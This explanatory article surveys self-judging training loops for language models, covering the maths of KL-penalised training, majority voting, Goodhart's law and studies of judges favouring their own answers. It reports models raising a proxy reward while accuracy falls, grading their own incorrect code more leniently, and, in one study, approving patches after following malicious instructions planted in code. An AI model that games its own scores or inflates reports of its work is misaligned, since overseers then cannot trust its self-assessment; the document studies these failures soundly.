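# Language models that judge their own work: whether self-evaluation caps improvement at the model's initial bias

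## What is a self-judging loop, and what is said to be wrong with it?

A self-judging loop is a method for improving a language model in which the model writes answers, scores them, and then either trains on the scores or uses them to revise its answers, and the cycle repeats. Developers use these loops when they have no answer key and too few people to grade the answers. Critics argue that the loop can only strengthen the preferences the model started with, so the model's performance stalls or even falls below its starting level.

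Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a loop of this kind on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. The model wrote four answers to each prompt. It then used a five-point marking scheme to assess each answer, writing a short justification before giving a score. Scores varied between readings, so the model marked every answer three times and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, labelled them better and worse, and discarded ties. They trained the model on 3,964 such pairs to favour the better answer, and the resulting model wrote and marked the answers for the next round.

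In a self-judging loop, the model is both the generator, which produces answers, and the judge, which scores them. (When reinforcement learning trains the generator, researchers also call it the policy.) The judge can also be a rule that computes a score from the model's outputs. The loop has little or no outside reference, meaning evidence of correctness that the model does not determine, such as a known answer, a program run, a proof checker or a human label. Yuan and colleagues used some outside reference before the first round, when they trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. They also used a different model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training. Within each round, however, all the scores came from the model itself.

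### How scores change the model

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, raises the probability of those with high scores and lowers the probability of those with low ones. The score that training raises is the proxy reward, so called because it stands in for the quality people actually want. Preference training works from better-and-worse pairs instead. The version in Yuan and colleagues' loop is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a simple loss on pairs pursues the same objective as fitting a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning against it. That objective is to maximise

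average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ the model at the start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have come apart: take answers from the new model, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes them than the old one did. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues want the penalty because a reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it learned from, and because without it the generator may shrink to a single high-reward answer.

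In the best model under this objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to one answer and 0 to all others, and the favoured answer starts at a probability of 1%. Its probability rises to 2.7% with β = 1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.1, whether or not the answer is right.

Repeated rounds weaken the penalty. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical defence of these loops, each round takes the current model as its new starting point, so a penalty of this kind limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. If the judge stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at β = 1 produce the same model as one round at β = 0.1.

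### Where the scores come from

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists self-reward as one of three main ways to design a reward, along with learned reward models and fixed rules. Self-reward comes in several kinds. The five-point marking scheme is a prompted verdict, in which the model reads an answer and writes out a judgement.

Scoring by agreement among samples doesn't require the model to read its own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and a majority vote picks the most frequent final answer as a pseudo-label, which is treated as correct because the model itself favoured it. Samples that match the pseudo-label score 1 and the rest score 0.

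Using the model's confidence as the score takes even less computation. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes confidence scores as measures of how concentrated the model's output distribution is, which are highest when the model puts all its probability on one continuation. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the simplest one, the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to the answer.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed agreement and confidence rewards together and found that both lead to sharpening, a shift of the model's probability towards the answers it already scores highest. They did not analyse general self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues, and they class self-verification, where the model checks an answer, as an external reward because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Their result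 therefore does not carry over, without further argument, to the verdicts a model gives when prompted to judge its own work.

Loops also differ in whether the judge changes during training. In ordinary training from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then freeze it. The judge's errors are then fixed too, and a generator has many chances to encounter them during long training. A judge that changes with the generator may lose those errors or develop worse ones. *RecurSE* (2026) compares the two arrangements and reports better results when the copy that supplies the rewards stays synchronised with the model in training, although the self-produced rewards eventually saturate. Confidence scores change with the model if the training program recomputes them from the current version. Majority votes also change, unless developers fix the pseudo-labels at the start.

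Finally, a model can revise its answers without any training. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguish revision from training by what persists. A revised answer disappears when the conversation ends, whereas a training update stays in the weights and affects later answers and, if the judge shares those weights, later scores. Long-running agents fall between the two, because an agent's account of its own progress can affect its next step even when the weights never change. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that such agents should be graded on records in external systems, and that the grader should not see the agent's own account.

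### Goodhart's law and the echo chamber

The usual objection to self-judging loops is Goodhart's law, which comes from economics. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, when discussing monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also gives the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He writes that in training from human feedback, the proxy reward usually keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines.

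*Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and two of them apply directly to self-judging. Regressional Goodhart happens because the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks a basketball team on height alone. Choosing the best of four answers that a model has marked itself has this fault in a mild form, since part of the winner's lead is marking error. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held, and it can change behaviour sharply with little warning. The KL penalty guards against this second mechanism but does little about errors the judge already makes on ordinary answers.

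In a self-judging loop, the law means that the judge's errors become part of the target. If a confident tone earns half a point, training treats that half point exactly like one earned by a correct step. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds that a model under enough pressure tends to satisfy the reward signal instead of the true objective when the signal is learnable and easier to satisfy. In the paper's six rounds of calibrating a judge, changing the content of the marking scheme brought no progress, and the only gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output. This result comes from a single system, but it suggests that some defects are hard to remove with better instructions.

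Most of the harm comes from false acceptances, where the judge accepts a wrong answer. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training on school mathematics raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The judge-truth gap, which is the share of answers accepted minus the share correct, was therefore more than 70 points after training.

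How much harm follows from Goodhart's law depends on the errors in the measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher values of the measure. The goal stays below its maximum in the weak case and falls to its minimum in the strong case. In the benign case it still reaches its maximum, even though it is no longer correlated with the measure at the top. The outcome is benign when the goal and error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. For example, if the two are independent with variances of 4 and 1, each extra point of score adds about 0.8 points of real quality. Their example of the strong case has a heavy-tailed error, where the largest errors tend to fall on the worst items. Selection is a simplified picture of training,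 and accuracy has an upper limit, unlike their normally distributed goal. Still, the result means that citing Goodhart's law establishes neither a ceiling nor a decline unless one also knows something about the judge's errors.

The generator may share the judge's errors. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in models that score the individual steps of a solution. Developers often train these judges on text from a model similar to the one under evaluation. Generator and judge then have the same "knowledge blind spots", and plausible falsehoods are reinforced instead of corrected. The survey calls this an echo chamber. A self-judging loop is the limiting case, because the same weights, or nearly the same, fill both roles. The echo chamber differs from exploitation of a judge, in which optimisation pressure leads the generator to answers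 that the judge overrates, because shared blind spots are present from the first round. It also differs from self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others.

### Three claims in one

The critics' thesis bundles together three claims, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the others untouched.

**The loop adds no information about what is right.** *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) makes this objection in a strong form, arguing that it is circular to use a model's judgement to justify other judgements of the same kind, and that neither a better model nor better calibration removes the circularity. The argument concerns whether anyone is entitled to trust the result. Accuracy could still improve, just as a person can catch mistakes in a long sum by rechecking it alone.

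**The loop amplifies whatever bias is present.** This is almost literally true of majority voting. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) summarises the existing theory as saying that training moves the model towards its initial majority answer on each problem, which helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. Amplification is therefore also why the method works, when it does. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters the other 60% over many different mistakes, voting will push its accuracy towards 100% without any new information.

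**Performance stops improving at, or ends below, a level fixed at the start.** The formula for the best model shows how either could happen. Suppose the starting model is right 20% of the time, makes one plausible mistake 10% of the time and makes other mistakes the remaining 70%. If a frozen judge accepts both the right answer and the plausible mistake, strong training moves nearly all the probability onto those two in their original two-to-one ratio. Accuracy rises from 20% to a ceiling of 67%, while the judge accepts almost everything. If the judge accepts only the plausible mistake, accuracy falls to almost nothing. This calculation doesn't apply to a judge that changes between rounds, and Yuan and colleagues let theirs update in the hope of avoiding such a limit.

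Accuracy does sometimes decline in self-judging loops. A severe decline is called collapse, the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising or stays high while true accuracy falls sharply. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training on entropy and self-certainty, both confidence scores, at first performed comparably to training on verified rewards but later left the model worse than before training. However, a decline alone does not show that self-judging caused it. Chen and colleagues report training runs for code in which accuracy rose and then fell, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward did check the answers. Attributing a decline to self-judging requires a matched run that uses an outside reference and does not decline.

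### Where the loop is wanted

Self-judging appeals most where outside reference is hardest to get. He and colleagues point to the cost of human labels, and to specialised fields where models approach or surpass the experts who would supply them. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) make the same two points in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* and ask how a model can keep improving once it matches its supervisors. Yuan and colleagues claim more boldly that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. Zheng and colleagues argue that human grading is also limited, because on olympiad-level problems checking the steps becomes harder than producing the answer, and graders may mark down valid reasoning that they cannot follow. In such fields, it is therefore often fairer to compare a self-judging loop with a tired or outmatched human grader than with a perfect answer key, which is not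 available.

This makes the thesis hard to test where it matters most. Researchers can tell whether accuracy has stalled only if they know the answers, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with an answer key that the loop has no access to. Majority voting also needs final answers that a program can compare, which many everyday tasks do not have.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) studied moral argument, which has no answer key. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on rewards it gave itself, came to write in the same prescriptive register whichever ethical framework the researchers assigned. It became more decisive but no better at judging. The researchers had first tested the judge on arguments written by people, where its overall preference matched its preference on rhetoric most often. On the trained model's own arguments, however, rhetoric tracked the reward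 less closely than dialectic and logic, the other two qualities measured, so the test had misidentified the judge's weakness.

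## Why can the loop not tell itself which answers are right?

Critics can cite the data-processing inequality to argue that a self-judging loop adds no information about which answers are right. Most such loops come close to meeting this theorem's conditions, but the theorem does not limit accuracy. The claim that accuracy stalls or falls rests on a separate argument about what happens when training raises a score that contains errors.

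### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write this for any function t as

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Enlarging a blurred photograph of a number plate may make the plate easier to read, but it can't recover a digit the camera didn't record.

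Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the inequality to self-training. Let X be the capability that the model is supposed to acquire and Pₜ the model's parameters in round t, with both treated as random variables. The model generates data from Pₜ, and training turns Pₜ and the data into Pₜ₊₁. If neither step uses any signal about X apart from Pₜ, and the random noise in sampling is independent of X, then

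I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

Each round can preserve or lose information about X, but it cannot add any. A better scoring method does not change this, because the judge's verdicts also come from Pₜ. Outside data or a check against the truth breaks the assumption and can add information. Few loops fully meet the assumption, since most use questions from people, and questions reveal something about a subject even without answers.

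Suppose a model has no information about which of two candidates won a local election, and names each half the time. A loop can train it to name the same candidate every time. The probability that this candidate won will still be one half, however many rounds the loop runs.

However, the inequality limits mutual information, not accuracy. If a model answers every yes-or-no question wrongly, its answers still contain complete information about the right ones, because reversing them would make them all correct. A training procedure that happened to do this would raise accuracy from 0% to 100% without adding any information. The inequality therefore allows both large gains and large losses in accuracy.

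Mutual information also ignores how much computation a reader needs to extract it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any fact about the message. But a reader with ordinary resources learns far more from the plain version. Xu and colleagues define a measure of usable information that depends on which prediction methods are available, and decryption increases it.

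*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same difficulty with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules and from playing itself, without human data. By the standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned next to nothing, yet it plays at a superhuman level. But it is weaker evidence for self-judging than it may seem, because the rules determine who won each practice game, and that result is an outside reference.

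Like the encrypted message, a long multiplication already determines its answer, and the model only has to work it out, but an election result doesn't follow from anything the model can compute. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that computation can make more of a fixed stock of information accessible but cannot create information about an external mechanism. The data-processing objection is therefore much stronger for facts about the world than for mathematics, where researchers run most of the experiments.

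### Hidden knowledge and sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) reply to the objection with "hidden knowledge", which a model contains but is hard to extract. On their account, self-improvement creates no knowledge and only makes existing knowledge easier to reach.

One source of hidden knowledge is that language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most probable complete answer may not start with the most probable token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.06. After B, one ending has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, starts with A and misses the most probable answer. Huang and colleagues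 show that finding this answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows an efficient general method, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

They define sharpening as a shift towards the answers a model scores highest. The score can be any self-reward, including the model's verdict when prompted to judge an answer, but their theorems use the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gives to the whole answer. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the highest-scoring answers.

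This definition does not include correctness, so a perfectly sharpened model could be wrong every time. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear in advance whether any self-reward tracks performance, and they rely on experiments to show that some do. Across seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers and keeping the most probable one was often more accurate than greedy decoding.

Even where high scores do go with good answers, the loop has to find the high-scoring answers. Huang and colleagues measure how hard this is with a coverage coefficient,

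C = average over questions of 1 / π₀(y*)

where π₀(y*) is the starting model's probability of giving its highest-scoring answer y*. If the model gives that answer half the time on 99 questions and once in 10,000 samples on the hundredth, the coefficient is about 102, nearly all of it due to one question. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better, under further assumptions about the model. Note that coverage concerns the answer the model scores highest, which may not be the right one.

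An experiment by He and colleagues shows hidden knowledge on a small scale. They trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. On the other three, the greedy answer changed, and the direction depended on whether the score favoured the correct answer. Two answers went from wrong to right, and on both problems the highest-scoring sample was usually right during training. One went from right to wrong, on a problem where the highest-scoring sample kept switching between right and wrong.

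### What training does with a wrong score

The formula for the best model under the KL-penalised objective follows from a short derivation. For a single question, let r(y) be the score of answer y, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective shows that any model π achieves

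β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best model. Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The outcome depends on the starting probabilities, the scores and β. Information about which answers are right can enter only through the scores, as it does when they come from an answer key. In a self-judging loop, the model produces both the scores and the starting probabilities.

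Suppose a model gives a right but plainly written answer 70% of the time and a wrong but polished one 30% of the time. Its judge favours polish, scoring the right answer 0.6 and the wrong one 0.8. The odds start at 7 to 3 in favour of the right answer. With β = 0.1, the 0.2 gap in scores multiplies these odds by e⁻², or about 0.14, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.70 to 0.24. The average score rises from 0.66 to 0.75, so anyone watching only the proxy reward would see progress. If the next round starts from the new model and keeps the same judge, the probability of the right answer falls to 0.04.

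The model can therefore end up much less accurate than it started, even though a simple vote among its original answers would usually have found the right one. The loop lost the model's useful information about this question because the judge disagreed with the generator and training followed the judge. Following the judge less strongly does less damage. With β = 1, the probability of the right answer would fall only to 0.66 after one round, and the right answer would remain the most likely one for any β above about 0.24.

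A confidence reward would have had the opposite effect here. When the score is the logarithm of the starting probability, the formula raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β = 1 this means squaring, so 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.84 and 0.16. The right answer gains because it was already ahead, and the wrong answer would have gained in the same way if it had been ahead.

### Majority voting

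He and colleagues work out the consequences for majority voting, with its scores of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Let p be the majority answer's probability at the start of a round. If the round reaches its optimum, the new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

so the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β). All other answers shrink in proportion, including the right one if it is among them.

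Suppose β = 1 and the most common wrong answer to a question has a probability of 0.40, the right answer 0.35, and the other wrong answers 0.25 in total. If every round reaches its optimum and the vote always picks the leading answer, the probabilities change as follows.

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
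| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A lead of five percentage points for the wrong answer is enough to nearly eliminate the right one within three rounds. If developers measured the KL penalty from the original model in every round, instead of from the current one, the wrong answer's probability would stop rising at 0.64.

Theorem 1 of He and colleagues generalises the pattern. If in every round the majority answer stays the same and its probability rises, that probability converges to one at the geometric rate e^(−1/β). The different lines of reasoning that lead to this answer keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of everything else falls to zero. He and colleagues checked this by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answers started with between 7% and 15% of the samples and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.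 An answer can evidently take over from a small initial share if every other answer has a smaller one.

The second condition, as He and colleagues state it, is too weak to guarantee convergence to one. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.45 to 0.475, with the increase halving each time, rises in every round but never passes 0.50. The proof in their appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to that round's optimum. This guarantees convergence to one, but the stated rate requires that every update reaches that optimum. With β = 1, full updates eventually remove 63% of the remaining gap per round, while updates that cover a tenth of the distance remove about 6%. In practice, He and colleagues make one gradient update per round, so the theorem is a better guide to where training ends than to how quickly it gets there.

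Even with full steps, the rate is exact only for the odds. In the table above, the probability outside the leading answer shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, which only gradually approach e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The appendix uses this limit as an upper bound on the factor, but the factors in early rounds are larger. Using the first round's factor as the bound instead fixes the argument, and convergence still follows.

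For the other agreement and confidence rewards, He and colleagues give only a proof sketch, which covers scores that rank answers in the same order as the model's own probabilities. They note that self-certainty, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from uniform, has to be treated separately.

### The ceiling

The theorem implies a ceiling on accuracy across a set of questions. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, it gives a wrong answer 0.6 and the right answer only 0.3. A single sample from this model is right 48% of the time. Majority voting pushes the right answer's probability towards 1 on the first 60 questions and towards 0 on the other 40. With β = 1 and full steps, accuracy rises to 54%, 58% and 59% over three rounds and never exceeds 60%.

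The starting model would also have scored sixty per cent without any training if its answer to each question had been chosen by majority vote. The loop trains the model to reach that score with a single answer per question, which saves computation every time someone uses it, but it finds no right answers that the vote had missed. Some developers of these methods acknowledge this limit. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which presents a way for models to learn from problems they write themselves, lists among its limitations that the method "can only amplify existing knowledge" and that consistent errors still get into the training data.

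If the proportions are reversed, with 40 questions of the first kind and 60 of the second, accuracy starts at 42% and the loop lowers it to the 40% ceiling. Accuracy rises by 40 points on each question whose majority answer is right and falls by 30 points on each question whose majority answer is wrong, so in this example the loop helps only if the first kind makes up more than three-sevenths of the total.

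### Does the majority stay the same?

The condition that the majority never changes is most likely to hold when each vote uses many samples. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to identify the most probable answer grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the vote needs at least hundreds of samples. He and colleagues normally use eight, which they consider enough for reasonable stability. But with eight samples, the right answer in the table would win the first vote about 44% of the time (splitting ties evenly and assuming that the other mistakes are too scattered to win). When it wins, a full step with β = 1 would raise its probability from 0.35 to 0.59 and lower the wrong answer's from 0.40 to 0.25.

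*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often the runner-up wins. Sampling noise in the early votes changes the gap between two close leaders, and once one of them is clearly ahead, the reward widens its lead. In the paper's simplest model, where training adjusts each answer separately, the runner-up wins if a normally distributed amount of noise exceeds the initial gap. Small training steps average out the noise, while large steps let a few votes decide the winner. The runner-up won 30% of the time in one simulated question with ten options, two close leaders and eight samples per vote.

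In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of the less likely answers also shifts the two most likely ones, and not always equally. The second most likely answer can therefore overtake the first even without any noise. Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on multiple-choice questions with three language models, making their predictions before training. Their predictions of which answer would end up most likely were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards.

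Their experiments still support half of Theorem 1. Training does settle on one answer, though not always the one that was ahead at the start. On 1,792 of the questions they kept training on for 300 steps, one answer reached a probability of 95%, and no other answer later overtook it.

The possibility of an upset does not tell the loop which answer is right. Noise that rescues a right answer in second place can equally overturn a right answer in first place. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the chance that a sample of votes fails to pick the most probable answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

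B + (1 − 2B)·V

More votes reduce V. The error moves towards zero if the most probable answer is right, and towards one if it is wrong. In the second case, the right answer can win only by chance, and more votes make that less likely. For example, a right answer with a probability of 0.45 wins the vote 38% of the time with nine samples but only about 16% of the time with 101.

Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority is generally impossible to identify without external supervision, since a decisive wrong majority looks exactly like a reliable right one. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that developers who have some labelled questions can still be misled. If the right answer leads on most of those questions, taking more votes can seem to help on every question while it entrenches errors on the rest.

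In actual training runs, the majority answer can also change, and a right answer that leads at first can lose. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed mathematics problems on which a small Llama model ended with a wrong answer. The right answer won the vote on these problems in about 58% of steps early in training, but almost never by the final third. Once the right answer had lost its lead, it rarely regained it. Because the sample includes only problems that ended with a wrong answer, these results don't establish how often the majority changes from wrong to right.

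### Does each question stand alone?

Theorem 1 treats each question separately, as if training on one had no effect on the others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, object that all questions share the model's parameters, so training on one question can change the answers to others. The 60% ceiling in the example assumes that this doesn't happen. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) names two results that would reveal this effect: a wrong majority that becomes right, and right answers to questions on which the model had produced none. Concentrating probability on each question's existing answers cannot produce either result on average. The paper reports signs of both on hard mathematics problems, which suggests that the ceiling in Theorem 1 is not a strict limit for a real network.

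## Does a model judge its own work too kindly?

The harm a self-judging loop does depends on how inaccurately the model scores its own answers before training begins. Many models favour their own answers, but recent experiments suggest that most of the bias in early estimates arose because models are poor at marking questions they can't answer. The scoring errors are largest where the model itself has made a mistake, which is also where accurate scores matter most.

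### Measuring self-preference

A model that prefers its own answer in 80% of comparisons is not biased if its answer really is better in 80% of them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore define self-preference bias as a difference:

bias = judge's preference for its own answer − true win rate of that answer

The first term is the average probability that the judge gives to its own answer when it compares two. The second is how often that answer is actually better, according to an answer key or a panel of other models. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, measured the difference between the two on questions about long passages. By its own verdicts, DeepSeek-V3 had a win rate of 73% against other models. Its true win rate was 66%, so its bias was seven points. Weaker models underrated their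 own answers.

Two opposite errors can hide inside the total. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. Let m be the average probability it gives to its own answer in those cases, and u the average probability it gives to its own answer when that answer is worse. Then

bias = (1 − a)·u − a·(1 − m)

The first part is unearned credit, and the second is merit that the judge missed. With a = 60%, m = 90% and u = 50%, the judge gives 20 points of unearned credit and misses 6 points of merit, so the bias is 14 points.

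If the judge decides by tossing a coin, m and u are both 50%, and the formula reduces to 50% − a. If its own answers are better only 30% of the time, the judge then appears to have a bias of 20 points in its own favour, even though it chose at random. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the judge treats its own answers differently from anyone else's.

### Style, familiarity and shared beliefs

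The early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 recognises its own text and found a link between self-recognition and self-preference. That year, Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, familiarity. Judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they could easily predict, and a model can usually predict its own text easily. If this is right, a prompted verdict works partly like a confidence reward, favouring text to which the model already assigns high probability.

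Mahbub and Feng tested whether hiding authorship would remove the bias. They looked at comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Judges that recognised their own answer were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it and to prefer it.

They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but it grew. Once the two answers sounded alike, the judge chose the one it agreed with, and it tended to agree with its own mistake because rewording can't remove a false belief that the generator and judge share. Style still had some influence. The three stronger models were more willing to accept the competitor's correct option when it came with reasoning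 they had written themselves.

### Merit, error and hard questions

Stronger models prefer their own answers more often, largely because their answers are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that answered more accurately also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When exactly one of the two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time.

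However, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer mistakes but were generally more likely to favor their own answer when it was wrong. Judges made this error less often when they reasoned at length before deciding.

As the coin-tossing example suggests, such figures may also reflect the difficulty of the problems. A model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell which solution is right, whoever wrote it. To separate this from favouritism, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer. They counted only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference, so a judge that tossed a coin would score zero.

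Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. In the news-summary tests that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 had favoured its own inferior summaries nearly half the time, but it favoured other models' inferior summaries even more, so its self-preference relative to the baseline was negative. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points more than other models' wrong answers, but this result comes from only 20 questions. Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict helped in some cases and increased self-preference in others, including for several Qwen models.

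Using the baseline changes how we explain the judge's errors but doesn't remove them. A training loop that rewards a wrong answer reinforces it, whether the judge favoured its own work or couldn't spot the mistake. Predicting the effect of training therefore requires the judge's total error rate on the generator's answers. The share due to self-preference matters for choosing a remedy, because switching to a different judge of equal ability would remove only that share.

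### Lenience and uneven lenience

A judge may also give high marks to everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use regression to separate general lenience from self-preference. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for the quality being marked, their model is

score = lenience + β · human score + γ · own + λ · family + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The coefficient β measures how closely the judge follows human marks, and γ is the bonus it adds to its own answers. If lenience is zero, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer that people mark at 0.5 would get 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

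Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted the statistical model to 5,364 answers from nine models, each marked by three people on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a positive bonus and also favoured models from their own families. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost no bonus, and Llama 3 8B gave itself a negative one. The estimates depend on the human marks, so if a model's answers really are better and the marks capture this imperfectly, γ includes part of the difference and overstates the bias.

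In a self-judging loop, every answer comes from the same model, so a constant bonus raises all the scores equally. Training of the kind described earlier depends on the differences between scores, which stay the same if every score rises by 0.25. A constant bonus does harm if the loop keeps every answer that scores above a fixed mark, because more wrong answers will pass. A bonus that is larger for wrong answers is worse, because it also distorts the ranking.

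Khullar and colleagues found this kind of uneven bonus. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Claude, to rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models rated their work either in the conversation where they had just produced it or in a new conversation, where the same work was presented as coming from a user. They were more generous in the original conversation, especially towards incorrect code. In the new conversation, 99% of the time a patch that passed its tests got a higher rating than one that failed. This fell to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that produced it.

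In one setting, models that had followed malicious instructions planted in code were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when they rated it as their own previous work. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, and more reasoning did not consistently help. Developers can avoid much of this problem by having the model grade each answer in a new conversation. They can miss the problem entirely if they test the judge only on text from other sources, where the effect was weak or absent.

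Results from other 2026 tests differ on how common self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names made little difference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in every model it tested on tasks with images, though GPT-4o's was relatively low. However, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of self-preference when leading models graded responses to child-safety prompts. Developers therefore can't assume that a figure from one task applies to another.

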